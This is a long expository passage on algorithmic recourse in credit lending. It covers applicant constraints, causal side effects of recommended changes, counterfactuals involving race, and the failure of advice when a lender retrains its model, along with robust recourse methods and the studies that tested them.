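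### Who decides what a person can change?

All of these numbers depend on judgements about what applicants can change. On the German credit data, Ustun and colleagues let applicants reduce the size and length of the requested loan, while Kothari and colleagues held both fixed. On Give Me Some Credit, Ustun and colleagues let the number of late payments go down, while Kothari and colleagues treated a history of late payment as permanent. Each choice is defensible for some applicants. Someone who wants to renovate a kitchen can borrow less and do part of the work, but someone who needs a car to get to work has to borrow enough to buy one.

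In practice, the lender would make these choices while knowing little about its applicants' lives. A list that lets everyone change income doesn't account for an applicant who cares for a parent and can't work longer hours. Kothari and colleagues respond to this objection by using only constraints that they consider indisputable and that hold for everyone. Real people face further constraints, so the true share of applicants without any option should be at least as high as the audit finds, and a model may shut people out even if the audit finds none.

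This reasoning is sound only if the constraints are indisputable. One of them, the fixed loan amount, can be disputed because an applicant can usually ask for less. Some of the people the audit of the German data counted as having no option might therefore have had one.

When people disagree about the constraints, Kothari and colleagues suggest running the test with only the constraints everyone accepts. If an applicant still has no option, the disagreement doesn't matter for her. *Responsiveness Verification* adds that an auditor can repeat the test under each proposed set of constraints to see whether the result changes, or remove one constraint at a time to find out which is blocking approval.

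### Asking the applicant

Lenders can answer the objection more directly by asking applicants what they can change. Budde and colleagues propose asking before generating any advice, so that the first recommendation doesn't include something the applicant can't do. They distinguish hard constraints, which are features she can't change, from soft constraints, which are changes she would find difficult. The lender could ask her to sort features into those she can and can't change. It could also ask her to rank the ones she can change, or to rate how hard each would be to change. The search then excludes the features she can't change and adds a penalty for changes she finds hard.

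In the simulations described earlier, an exhaustive search found no realistic route to approval for most applicants who could change only one feature. Budde and colleagues also tested a neural network that is much faster and treats realism as a preference instead of a requirement. It found changes that would win approval for 84% of the applicants with one changeable feature, but only 26% of the resulting profiles were at least as typical of the data as the applicant's original one. The lender can tell most of these applicants that they have no realistic way to qualify, or it can give them advice that would make many of them very unusual borrowers.

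In the exhaustive search, the average cost of the recommendations rose modestly, from 0.057 with four changeable features to 0.077 with one. But this average doesn't capture the full effect of having fewer options, because it leaves out people for whom the search found no recommendation that would work.

Soft constraints left fewer applicants without advice. When simulated applicants ranked the four features but ruled none out, the exhaustive search found advice for 96% of them, the same share as when they expressed no preferences. The share told to change a feature they ranked as hardest fell from 61% to between 39% and 49%, depending on how the search converted rankings into penalties. A person who ranks income as hardest to change because she can't raise it may still be told to earn more, so the lender needs to ask separately what she can't change.

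Budde and colleagues also review studies with real users. In one, people found the process less frustrating when they could rule out features or set limits on them, but setting priorities took more mental effort. Budde and colleagues warn that people may consider a decision fairer just because somebody asked for their views, so greater satisfaction doesn't prove the advice has improved.

Asking whether any available action would help an applicant can also reveal differences between groups that standard tests miss. Ustun and colleagues found that the difficulty of recourse could differ between men and women with similar predicted risk, even though their model didn't use gender. Budde and colleagues later assigned simulated applicants a race at random, with no effect on their finances or on the model's decisions. Every applicant could change only two features. For 90% of the white applicants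 and 5% of the others, these were likely to be income and savings. For the rest, they were likely to be the size and length of the loan.

When the researchers ignored these limits, recourse looked much the same for both racial groups. When they included them, recourse was harder for non-white applicants and the advice they received was less realistic. Non-white women fared worst because recourse was already harder for women in these data. The researchers built the racial difference into the simulation, so the result isn't evidence about the size of any real gap. It shows that a lender could test its advice for fairness and find nothing wrong, even though one group is less able to follow the advice.

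Budde and colleagues assume that applicants will say truthfully what they can do, since misstating it only gets them less suitable advice. For applicants who have no options even when they answer truthfully, the researchers suggest that governments or other third parties could share the burden, for example through public support. Applicants would then have a reason to exaggerate their constraints, because doing so might get them more help.

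## Salary and savings: when changing one feature changes others

Even an applicant who can do exactly what a lender recommends may get bad advice, because changing one feature often changes others. People who earn more usually save more, and they usually spend more too. A counterfactual explanation leaves out such effects, so the changes it lists may be larger or smaller than the ones she needs to make.

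Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, defines the independence assumption to mean that no input to the model is a direct cause of any other input. He considers it obvious that this rarely holds.

### A raise that also builds savings

Karimi and colleagues describe an applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender adds her salary to five times her bank balance and approves the loan if the total reaches $225,000. Her total is $75,000 + 5 × $25,000 = $200,000, so she is $25,000 short. If only one feature changes, she needs either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

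Now suppose that people in her position save 30% of their salary. A raise of d dollars then adds d to her salary and 0.3d to her balance, which increases her total by d + 5 × 0.3d = 2.5d. Her total must rise by 25,000, so d is 10,000. At a salary of $85,000 she would have $28,000 in the bank, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The $25,000 raise in the counterfactual explanation is two and a half times what she needs. If she thinks a salary of $100,000 is out of reach, she may give up on a loan she could have had.

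The example simplifies how people save, because its equation ties the balance to the current salary and leaves out time. Someone who saved 30% of a $75,000 salary would add $5,000 to her account in under three months and would qualify without a raise.

### A raise that also increases spending

Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example in which the side effect hurts the applicant. She has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5, on an arbitrary scale, and the lender approves the loan if her income exceeds her spending by at least 1. The difference is now 0.5, so the lender tells her that an income of 1.5 would have been enough. But for each unit of extra income, her spending goes up by α. After a raise of δ, the difference is

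(1 + δ) − (0.5 + αδ) = 0.5 + (1 − α)δ

This reaches 1 when δ = 1 / (2(1 − α)). (The preprint misprints a sign and the starting income in this calculation, but its final formula is correct.) The table shows what happens for several values of α:

| Share of extra income she spends (α) | Difference after the recommended raise of 0.5 | Raise she needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.625 |
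| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | No raise is enough |

The recommended raise is enough only if she spends none of it. If she spends half of it, she needs a raise twice as large, and if she spends 80%, she needs one five times as large. If she spends more than the whole raise (α above 1), any raise takes her further from qualifying for the loan.

The applicant with the savings gets her loan but works harder than she had to, while the applicant with the spending follows all the lender's advice and still doesn't get one. A lender can sometimes tell which mistake it will make without knowing any of the equations, because it can be fairly sure that a raise increases both savings and spending. If its model counts savings in an applicant's favour and leaves out spending, the raise it recommends will tend to be larger than necessary. If the model counts spending against her and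 leaves out savings, the recommended raise will tend to be too small. If the model uses both, the lender needs to know how large the effects are to tell which mistake it will make.

Side effects can also cancel the benefit of a recommended change entirely. Karimi and colleagues imagine a farming team learning that its rice would grow better at a higher altitude. The temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of elevation, so moving the field also cools the crop, and the predicted yield may stay the same.

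### When a counterfactual explanation is enough

Suppose a person makes the changes in a counterfactual explanation. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, she will end up with exactly the features it describes only if those changes don't affect her other features. In that case she can rely on the explanation, and if no feature affects any other, she can rely on every explanation.

The bank balance meets this condition because it doesn't affect salary. If an aunt gives the applicant $5,000, the applicant will get the loan, and the lender can promise this without knowing anything about how people save. Salary doesn't meet the condition, and a salary of $100,000 would get her the loan only because the side effect on her savings happens to help her. A lender could avoid this problem by recommending changes only to features that affect nothing else. But Karimi and colleagues point out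 that the lender then couldn't advise her to look for a better-paid job.

The applicant in the spending example could also meet the explanation's conditions by keeping her spending the same after her raise. She would have to save the whole raise, which might be harder than getting it. The usual distance measures assign no effort to this because her spending doesn't change.

Beckers shows how an applicant can go wrong if she doesn't know which features to leave alone. In his version of the loan example, savings equal an initial deposit plus 30% of income. The bank tells an applicant that an income of $50,000 and a deposit of $25,000 are enough for a loan. This is true, since they give her $40,000 in savings and a total of $250,000. But she concludes that she doesn't need that much in savings and spends $20,000. Her total falls to $150,000, and the bank rejects her.

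Beckers proposes that an explanation should also list the features that people shouldn't interfere with. If savings are on that list, they can still rise with a person's income instead of staying constant, but the person shouldn't dip into them.

### Working out the side effects

To do without the independence assumption, a lender has to calculate how one person's other features will respond when she acts. Karimi and colleagues use a three-step procedure developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For the applicant who earns $75,000, it goes as follows:

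1. Abduction: use her actual features to work out the unobserved factors. Saving 30% of her salary would give her $22,500, but she has $25,000, so other factors account for $2,500.
2. Action: replace the equation for the feature she changes with its new value. Her salary is now $85,000.
3. Prediction: recalculate the features that depend on it. Her balance is now 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000.

Abduction makes the result specific to her. An average person with a salary of $85,000 would have only $25,500 in the bank, for a total of $212,500, and would be rejected. Abduction also assumes that the other factors will still be worth $2,500 when she reapplies, though her circumstances may have changed by then.

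When we set a feature to a new value in the second step, its usual causes no longer affect it, which is often unrealistic. Suppose the applicant gets a raise of only $5,000 and her balance has to go up by $4,000. If she keeps saving 30% of her salary, $1,500 of that comes from the raise, so she needs only $2,500 from her family. If we set her balance directly, we would count the full $4,000 as her effort.

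Karimi and colleagues therefore also allow additive interventions, which add an amount to a feature while its usual causes continue to operate. Some actions can only be additive. For example, a dose of insulin adds to the insulin in a patient's blood but doesn't stop the body from regulating it.

They leave actions that directly change several features, such as taking a new job, for later work. A causal model that links salary to savings wouldn't have predicted that the applicant who changed jobs would lose three years of tenure.

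### The cheapest action instead of the nearest profile

Once a lender can calculate side effects, it can search for the action that costs the applicant least. Karimi and colleagues call this recourse through minimal interventions:

minimise cost(A) over all feasible actions A, subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x_F)

Here x_A is the list of the applicant's features after action A and all its side effects. The cost counts only what she changes directly. In simulating the savings example, they divide each change by the range of that feature. By this measure, adding $5,000 to the balance counts as about twice as large a change as a $10,000 raise. A search for the nearest profile still picks the $5,000, because the raise changes two features and so moves her further from her original profile.

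They also prove that the best intervention never takes more effort than following a counterfactual explanation that works, because following the explanation is one of the actions included in the search.

To see how large the difference can be, Karimi and colleagues used the German credit data with four features: gender, age, the amount of credit and the repayment period. They assumed that gender and age affect the amount, and that the amount affects the repayment period. They estimated these effects with linear regression.

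One man in the data was 32 and wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months, and the model classed him as a risk. According to the nearest counterfactual, he would have been approved at 38. The easiest intervention was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which also shortened the repayment period to 22 months. By the researchers' measure, this took 42% less effort than following the counterfactual. Among 50 people the model had classed as risks, following counterfactual explanations took 39% more effort on average than the easiest interventions when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

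The proof already guarantees that interventions can't do worse, so the experiment shows only how much better they do. The size of that improvement depends on the causal model, which the researchers assumed and then used both to find the actions and to check that they worked. It also depends on the cost measure. The man would get 41% less money, which doesn't help him if he needs the full amount.

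Budde and colleagues report that theoretical work has also found that assuming independence can make the advice less likely to work and can require people to change more features than necessary.

### Features that change only indirectly

If no feature affects any other, a feature changes only when someone acts on it directly. There is then no difference between a feature that can change and one that a person can change. When features do affect one another, the difference matters, and the search that Karimi and colleagues propose treats each class in its own way:

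| Class | Example | What the search allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immutable | Race | No change, whether direct or indirect |
| Mutable but not actionable | Credit score | Change only as a side effect of other actions |
| Actionable | Bank balance | Direct change, if certain conditions hold |

A method that classifies every feature as either fixed or changeable handles credit scores badly. If it treats the score as changeable, it may recommend that an applicant raise it without showing her how. If it treats the score as fixed, it leaves out the benefits of paying off debt and may wrongly report that she has no way to get the loan.

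Whether someone can change an actionable feature may depend on their other features. For example, someone may need a permanent visa to apply for credit, and a patient may have to bring his blood pressure under control before he can have heart surgery.

### The case for leaving causes out

Wachter and colleagues defended leaving causes out partly because people can use explanations to check their files for errors, which the researchers consider sensible to treat as independent. Suppose the applicant with $25,000 in the bank really earns $100,000, but a clerk typed $75,000 by mistake. Correcting her salary doesn't change her balance, so her total becomes $225,000 and she gets the loan, just as the counterfactual explanation implies. The causal calculation would give the wrong answer, because if her true salary were $85,000, correcting the file would bring her total to only $210,000.

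Their other argument is that accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain. They tested their method on diabetes risk data with features such as age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. They thought it would be extremely challenging to model how such features affect one another and to explain the result to a lay audience. They granted that an accurate causal model might help experts, such as doctors choosing a treatment.

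The argument about errors works for checking and contesting a decision, but not for advice. Karimi and colleagues add that leaving out the causal model doesn't avoid causal assumptions, because anyone who uses a counterfactual explanation as advice assumes either that the features don't affect one another or that people can hold the other features constant without extra effort. But they accept that building a causal model is difficult, and their method needs the true one, which researchers rarely have.

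### When nobody knows the true causal model

Without the true causal model, a lender may not know how strongly features affect one another, or even which ones affect which.

In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove that if the features a person changes affect others, nobody can guarantee that the advice will work without knowing the true equations relating the features. This holds for any amount or kind of data.

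Plečko and colleagues give an abstract example of why data can't settle the matter, which works as a story about a budgeting course. Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 1 on a budgeting test. U stands for everything else that affects a person's score, and it follows a normal distribution around zero. Here are two possible causal models:

| | Score without the course | Score with the course |
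| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | U | 1 + U |
| Model B | U | 1 − U |

In both models, the course raises the average score by 1. The spread of scores is also the same, because U is as likely to be positive as negative. Even a randomised trial couldn't distinguish the models, since nobody observes the same person's score both with and without the course. But the difference matters to an applicant who scored 0.5 without the course. If she takes it, she will score 1.5 under model A and get the loan, or 0.5 under model B and be no better off.

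Model B is odd because it implies that whatever helps people without the course holds them back once they take it. A lender might reasonably dismiss the model, but would be relying on judgement rather than data.

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues also measured how often advice fails when the equations are wrong. They simulated loan applicants with seven features, including education, income and savings. They then generated advice using equations fitted to the simulated data, and checked it against the true ones. The table shows how often the advice worked for three types of decision model:

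| Equations behind the advice | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True equations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fitted straight lines | 19% | 80% | 94% |
| Fitted curves | 41% | 87% | 92% |
| Many possible equations, with a safety margin | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For logistic regression, the advice from the fitted lines required almost as much change as the advice from the true equations, yet it failed four times out of five. It probably often fell just short of the decision boundary. Advice that aims exactly at the boundary can fail if the causal model is slightly wrong, just as it can if a raise is slightly too small.

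The method in the last row averages over many equations that could have produced the data. It recommends an action only if

E[h] ≥ 0.5 + γ × SD[h]

Here h is the applicant's score after the action, and 0.5 is the score she needs. E[h] is the average of h over the possible outcomes, SD[h] is how much h varies across them, and γ sets how cautious the method is. In a simulation where the researchers gave the method the correct causal graph (the diagram of which features affect which), the advice worked for everyone when γ was 2.5. It required about 14% more effort than the best possible advice for logistic regression, and about 7% more for the other two models.

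Data often can't determine the causal graph. In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) give the example of a mortgage applicant whose savings and debt are related. The data can't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents people from saving. The easiest action under each assumption fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works in either case, because it no longer matters which one affects the other.

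Sometimes no action works under every possible causal graph. Suppose a lender looks only at debt, and the applicant can change only her savings. Saving more helps her if savings reduce debt, but not if debt affects savings and savings have no effect on debt. In that case, the lender has no other action to recommend.

Li and colleagues compared two methods. The strict one recommends an action only if it works under every candidate graph, while the looser one allows the action to fail under up to 20% of them. They tested both on 1,000 simulated people with 20 features each. The strict method found advice for 341 people, and following it got 251 of them the decision they wanted. The looser method found advice for more people, 436, but it worked for only 184. All 436 recommendations had passed a second check against equations the researchers had fitted to the data.

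In the researchers' loan simulation, the strict method found advice for 94% of applicants when they could change their savings directly, but for only 20% when they couldn't. When the researchers used eight candidate graphs instead of four, the 20% fell to 2%.

Even these methods assume that the true graph is among the candidates and that no hidden factor affects more than one feature. Other recent work assumes more. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), for example, takes the causal model as given and leaves uncertainty about the graph for future research.

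A lender without a causal model could still word its advice more carefully. It could tell the applicant with the spending to earn 0.5 more and save all of it. It could tell the applicant with the savings that a $25,000 raise would be enough as long as her balance doesn't fall, and that a smaller one may be enough if she saves part of it. Both statements are true under any causal model because they include the condition that a counterfactual explanation leaves out.

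### Changing race and nothing else

Counterfactual explanations that mention race or gender can help people contest a decision, even though nobody expects applicants to change either. For these features, the independence assumption raises a different problem, which is whether it makes sense to change someone's race and nothing else.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, discuss Nora, who earns $40,000 and whose mortgage application an algorithm has denied. One possible explanation is that she would have got the mortgage if she had earned $60,000. Another is that she would have got it if she hadn't been Latina. The second explanation involves a version of Nora who differs only in her race. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that whether such a person is conceivable depends on what race is, and they describe three views:

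- Biological essentialists see race as a set of inherited traits, such as skin colour and hair texture. On this view, it is at least possible to imagine changing Nora's race alone.
- Sceptics hold that races don't exist, so there is nothing to change.
- Social constructivists hold that history and power relations created racial categories. On this view, it is hard to say how much of Nora's life would stay the same if she weren't Latina.

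Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that only the biological view seems to fit the counterfactual, and they reject that view as scientifically outdated.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, defend treating race as a cause. They suggest that researchers can intervene on one aspect of it, such as the race that other people perceive. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people don't agree on what perceived race is either. Their objection seems too strong for some experiments. A researcher who sends employers identical CVs under different names can measure the effect of the name without a theory of race.

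Kusner and colleagues also allow other features to change. They consider a prediction fair if it would be the same had the person belonged to another group, and they use a causal model to work out which other features, such as an exam score, would then differ. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) describes this as "changing what needs to be changed". Kasirzadeh and Smart present the approach as holding a person's other features constant, but its definition doesn't require that.

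This avoids the independence assumption, but someone has to write an equation for how race affects exam scores. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reports that researchers still dispute whether such interventions make sense. It cites the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who objects that counterfactuals reduce race to outward signs such as skin colour, and the philosopher Lily Hu, who argues that causal theories of race inevitably involve moral and political judgements. Kasirzadeh and Smart want developers to state these judgements openly, including what they take race to be, whom they consulted and why they hold certain features constant.

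A narrower claim is true despite all of these objections. If the lender changes only the race field in Nora's file and the model's decision changes, then the model uses race, whatever race is. But this test can't detect any influence of race that works through other features. If the lender deletes the race field, no counterfactual explanation will include race, even if past discrimination has lowered the incomes and savings that the model still uses.

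## Lending models retrained before the applicant reapplies

An applicant may follow a lender's advice exactly, with no unwanted side effects, and still get a rejection because the lender has replaced its model in the meantime. Lenders retrain their models when they collect new data, correct old data or switch to a different type of model. (An applicant's circumstances can also change while the model stays the same, and people who follow the advice can change the data that the next model learns from. Later sections cover both.)

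The invented lender with the two-feature rule shows how little has to change. Under that rule (one point for each $1,000 of income, two for each year in the job, approval at 60), the applicant with $48,000 and three years in her job needed a $6,000 raise. Suppose she gets it within days, which brings her to exactly 60. Before she reapplies, the lender retrains its model, which now gives 0.98 points for each $1,000 and 2.1 points for each year. Her new score is:

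0.98 × 54 + 2.1 × 3 = 52.92 + 6.3 = 59.22

The lender rejects her, although neither weight has changed by more than 5%. She would now need an income of about $54,800. The new model isn't stricter with everyone. Someone who earns $40,000 and has been in their current job for ten years also scored exactly 60 under the old model and now scores 60.2.

The nearest counterfactual lies right at the decision boundary, so a small change in the model can make it fail, as can a slightly smaller raise. With an income of $56,000, the first applicant would have scored 61.18 under the new model and got her loan.

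Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, work out how the failure rate depends on this margin. They consider a linear model whose boundary moves away from the applicants by a distance δ. They assume that recommendations overshoot the old boundary by varying distances, which follow an exponential distribution with mean m. The share of recommendations that fail is then:

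1 − e^(−δ/m)

If the amounts by which recommendations exceed the required income follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $1,000, a $1,000 rise in the requirement makes 63% of them fail. A $100 rise makes about 10% fail. The exponential distribution is a simplification, but recommendations with smaller margins are easier to invalidate whatever the distribution. Rawal and colleagues also show, under similar assumptions, that recommendations that require smaller changes are more likely to fail on average, so a method that looks for the smallest change favors the advice least likely to survive retraining.

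### When the lender gets new data

Rawal and colleagues then measured how often this happens with real data. They trained a model on one dataset, generated recommendations for the people it rejected, trained the same type of model on a second dataset, and counted how many of the recommended profiles the new model rejected. They used three pairs of datasets:

- Records of about 8,400 bail decisions from 1978 and 8,600 from 1980.
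- Records of 129 students in Jordan and 122 in Kuwait, which the models used to predict whether a student would pass.
- The German credit data and a later version that corrected errors in it.

The table shows the share of recommendations from the 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues that the second model rejected:

| Model | Bail, 1978 to 1980 | Students, Jordan to Kuwait | German credit, original to corrected |
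| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 98% | 66% | 4% |
| Random forest | 1% | 76% | 37% |
| XGBoost | 0.5% | 57% | 24% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Small neural network | 91% | 50% | No recommendations found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30% | 0% |

The logistic regression models for bail were about 94% accurate on the first dataset and 95% on the second, yet almost every recommendation failed. Using a causal model didn't reliably prevent failures either. Rawal and colleagues had one only for the German data, where recommendations that took causes into account failed 0% of the time with logistic regression and 96% of the time with a random forest.

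The study shows that retraining can invalidate nearly all of a lender's advice, but not how often this happens in lending. The student samples are tiny, and moving from Jordan to Kuwait is more like applying to a different institution than returning to the same one. The study's only credit dataset changed because researchers corrected errors, not because time had passed. The results also depend heavily on implementation details. A later study, discussed below, used the same correction to the German data, the same recourse method and the same type of model, but found a failure rate of 46% instead of 4%.

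### Teaching the new model the old advice

In *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, Ferrario and Loi (2020) use the term "unfortunate counterfactual event" for a case in which a person carries out a recommendation, but the lender's retrained model makes the same unfavourable decision as before. They argue that repeated events of this kind would damage trust in the lender, and that a lender can't realistically avoid them by never retraining.

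Their remedy is for the lender to keep every counterfactual it has issued and add it to the new training data as if it were a real applicant with the favourable outcome. In the example, the lender would add a borrower with an income of $54,000, three years in her job and a repaid loan. The new model would then tend to approve people with those features, though it might not approve all of them. Before choosing a new model, the lender could check how many of its past counterfactuals each candidate model would approve, and give priority to the ones that people are most likely to act on.

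This is easy to do because it changes the data and not the training method. But the added borrowers are fictitious, so nobody has observed them repaying. Their outcomes are the old model's predictions for people at its decision boundary, where those predictions were least certain. If the lender retrained because people with such profiles had started to default, adding hundreds of fictitious borrowers who repaid would bring back part of the error the lender was trying to fix.

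### Equally accurate models that disagree

Advice can also fail when a lender retrains on the same data, because many different models can fit those data about equally well. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) studied its effect on recourse by generating advice with one model and testing it on others with similar error rates, using two credit datasets. Advice that stayed close to the profiles of real, creditworthy people usually carried over to other models better than advice to make the smallest change.

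One applicant in their study had made three payments 30 to 59 days late, none 60 to 89 days late and four more than 90 days late. The method of Ustun and colleagues recommended one fewer payment 30 to 59 days late and two more 60 to 89 days late, which works only because of a quirk in one model. The method that stayed close to real profiles recommended no late payments at all, which would help him under almost any credit model but is much harder to do. Pawelczyk and his co-authors prove that, with a perfect description of which profiles are realistic, such advice requires a change less than twice as large as the smallest one that would reverse the decision, but they expect the difference to be larger in practice.

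Even a new random seed can be enough to make advice fail. A neural network starts training from random weights, so two networks trained on identical data usually differ slightly. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, trained 100 networks that differed from the original only in their random seed and another 100 that each left out one person's record. They tested a method that looks for the smallest change, and then their own method, Stable Neighbor Search (SNS). SNS starts from a counterfactual and searches nearby for a point where the network is more confident and its score changes more gradually. The table gives failure rates and average distances:

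| Data | Smallest change: one record removed | Smallest change: new seed | Distance | SNS: new seed | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German credit | 36% | 56% | 4.49 | 6% | 6.23 |
| US home equity credit | 55% | 61% | 0.11 | 0% | 1.71 |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 27% | 72% | 2.65 | 4% | 4.68 |

On the home equity data, SNS eliminated the failures but required changes about 15 times as large. That may be more than necessary, since another method in the study had failure rates of 4% and 11% at a distance of 0.32.

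Black and colleagues prove that a larger change doesn't reliably take a person further from the boundary in a neural network, although it does in a linear model. A neural network can have several boundaries, so moving away from one may bring a person closer to another. Distance explained at most 17% of the variation in failure rates in any of their datasets, and usually about 5%. On the German data, one method recommended changes more than four times as large as another's, but its advice failed almost as often when the seed changed (56% against 61%). Telling applicants to make larger changes is therefore a poor safeguard if the lender uses a neural network.

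Failures of this kind are hard to justify to an applicant. The lender has a reason to change its decision if new data show that people like her often default, but not if it only retrained the model with a different random seed.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

A lender can prepare for retraining by recommending changes that would satisfy a range of future models. The first method to do this was ROAR (Robust Algorithmic Recourse), which Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) presented in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*. It solves the following problem:

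minimise over x: max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f_(w+δ)(x), 1) + λ × cost(x_F, x)

Here w stands for the current model's weights, δ is a change to them, and Δ is the set of changes the lender considers plausible. The loss ℓ is large when the changed model gives the recommended profile x a score far from approval, and λ controls how much weight the method gives to keeping the cost low. An ordinary search uses the loss under the current model, while ROAR uses the highest loss under any model in the set. It works in four steps:

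1. Start from the applicant's actual features.
2. Find the plausible change in the weights that would hurt the current proposal most.
3. Adjust the proposal a little to improve its score under those weights, without raising its cost too much.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the proposal stops improving.

Suppose the invented lender expects each weight to change by at most 5%. The worst case for the applicant is 0.95 points for each $1,000 of income and 1.9 points for each year in the job. Her three years would be worth 5.7 points, so she would need an income of (60 − 5.7) / 0.95 = 57.16, or about $57,200. Her raise would have to be about $9,200 instead of $6,000. With that raise, no change to the weights within the 5% limit could lead to a rejection. ROAR doesn't guarantee this, because it weighs approval against how much the applicant must change instead of strictly requiring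 approval.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on the correction to the German credit data, on loans to small businesses in California from different years between 1989 and 2012, and on student records from two Portuguese schools. These are the results for logistic regression. The cost is the sum of the changes in all features, on a common scale:

| Data | Wachter: advice still works | Wachter: cost | ROAR: advice still works | ROAR: cost |
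| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German credit, corrected | 54% | 1.02 | 94% | 3.13 |
| Small-business loans, different years | 31% | 3.57 | 98% | 3.14 |
| Student grades, different school | 29% | 8.37 | 67% | 10.88 |

On the German data, the more reliable advice required about three times as much change. On the small-business loans, ROAR's advice seems to be more reliable and to require less change than the 2017 method's, but only because the 2017 method missed smaller changes that would have worked. The method of Ustun and colleagues found advice requiring an average change of 1.50, less than half of ROAR's, although only 16% of it remained valid. Upadhyay and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the extra change required, but it isn't very informative because at 95% confidence one of its terms already exceeds the greatest possible distance between two people.

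ROAR handles neural networks by approximating them with a linear model near the applicant. This approximation can be poor. On the German data, only 78% of ROAR's recommendations worked for the original network and 72% for the new one.

### Robust methods in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, researchers could hardly compare robust methods, because each team tested its own method on the kind of model change it had in mind. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested six robust methods on the same eight kinds of change, including new random seeds, added or deleted records, mislabelled outcomes and different network sizes. They created 25 changed models of each kind for every original network. These are some of the results for home equity credit:

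| Method | Advice that works before and after the change | Average change per feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wachter and colleagues | 52% | 0.44 |
| ROAR | 86% | 0.48 |
| APΔS | 94% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | 98% | 0.92 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 100% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100% | 1.37 |

BetaRCE, from 2025, trains 32 versions of the model on resampled data and looks for advice that would lead nearly all possible versions to approve the applicant. RobX tests whether small random changes to the recommended profile would affect the score. If so, it moves the profile towards that of a real person whom the model approves with more confidence.

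Across the study's four datasets, the eight kinds of change altered only about 3% of the models' predictions on average. Yet almost half of the 2017 method's advice failed on the home equity data, because people who follow it end up in the region where similar models give different predictions.

APΔS did well on this dataset while recommending even smaller changes than the 2017 method, but its performance depends heavily on how the model changes. It has a probabilistic guarantee against small random changes in a network's weights. On a medical dataset, 94% of its advice remained valid after such changes, but only 11% did after retraining from scratch with a new random seed, which the guarantee doesn't cover. A lender that tells applicants its advice is "robust" should therefore say what kind of model change it has tested.

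The tests behind RobX's perfect score don't cover a recession or a change in who applies, because the benchmark's new records came from the same population as the old ones. Kostrzewa and Zięba also let every feature change, whereas real applicants can't change their past. The strict setting required about 40% more change than the balanced one and gained almost nothing, so a lender that chooses the most cautious setting may demand extra effort from applicants for little benefit. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a single setting for how favourable the average score from a group of models must be. The lender can adjust it without retraining anything.

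Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, looks at how much harder it is to satisfy many models at once. His method, ORPM, repeatedly looks for the best advice for a weighted group of models, then gives more weight to the models that score it worst. He tested 24 linear models of the German credit data, with a limit of 2 on how far each person could move. On average, 92.5% of people could satisfy a given model. Only 64.4% could satisfy every model if allowed different changes for each, and 57.2% could satisfy all 24 with the same change. When he raised the limit to 5, ORPM found advice that all 24 models accepted for 99.7% of people. Robust advice is therefore often out of reach for people who can't make large changes.

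But a lender's next model may not be in the group. Jabbari tested the advice on 50 further models of similar accuracy. With the higher limit, all 50 accepted 99% of the advice on the German data. On the Give Me Some Credit data, all 24 original models accepted the advice for everyone, but no one's advice satisfied all 50 further models. This is a demanding test, since an applicant needs approval only from the one model the lender is using. Still, it shows that agreement among the models a lender has tried is, by itself, weak evidence of how the next one will decide.

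### Treating the explanation as a promise

All of these methods require the applicant to do more so that the lender can retrain freely. The lender could instead bear the risk. Wachter and colleagues suggested, in a passage that Ferrario and Loi quote, that a firm could agree by contract to give a person the decision she wants if she meets the terms of the counterfactual within a set period. The lender could still replace its model, and would only have to keep a record of the explanation and approve her if she returned with the features it described.

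Keeping a promise to approve an applicant after retraining the model might cost the lender money. Suppose the lender earns $1,800 in interest on a one-year loan of $10,000 if the borrower repays, and loses $6,000 if she defaults. It breaks even when the probability of default is 1,800 / 7,800, or about 23%, so it rejects anyone above that. If an applicant has done what the lender asked, but the new model estimates her probability of default at 25%, the lender's expected result from approving her is 0.75 × $1,800 − 0.25 × $6,000, a loss of $150. If a recession has raised her probability of default to 40%, the expected loss is $1,320.

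After a minor retraining, applicants who followed the advice are still close to the decision boundary, where the lender roughly breaks even, so keeping its promises to them costs little. When the economy changes a lot, all of these promises become expensive at once. Ferrario and Loi warn that a bank that honoured every explanation in a severe downturn could fail. They argue that it would be unethical for lenders to adopt this as a rule, because if they all did, the financial system might collapse and nobody could borrow.

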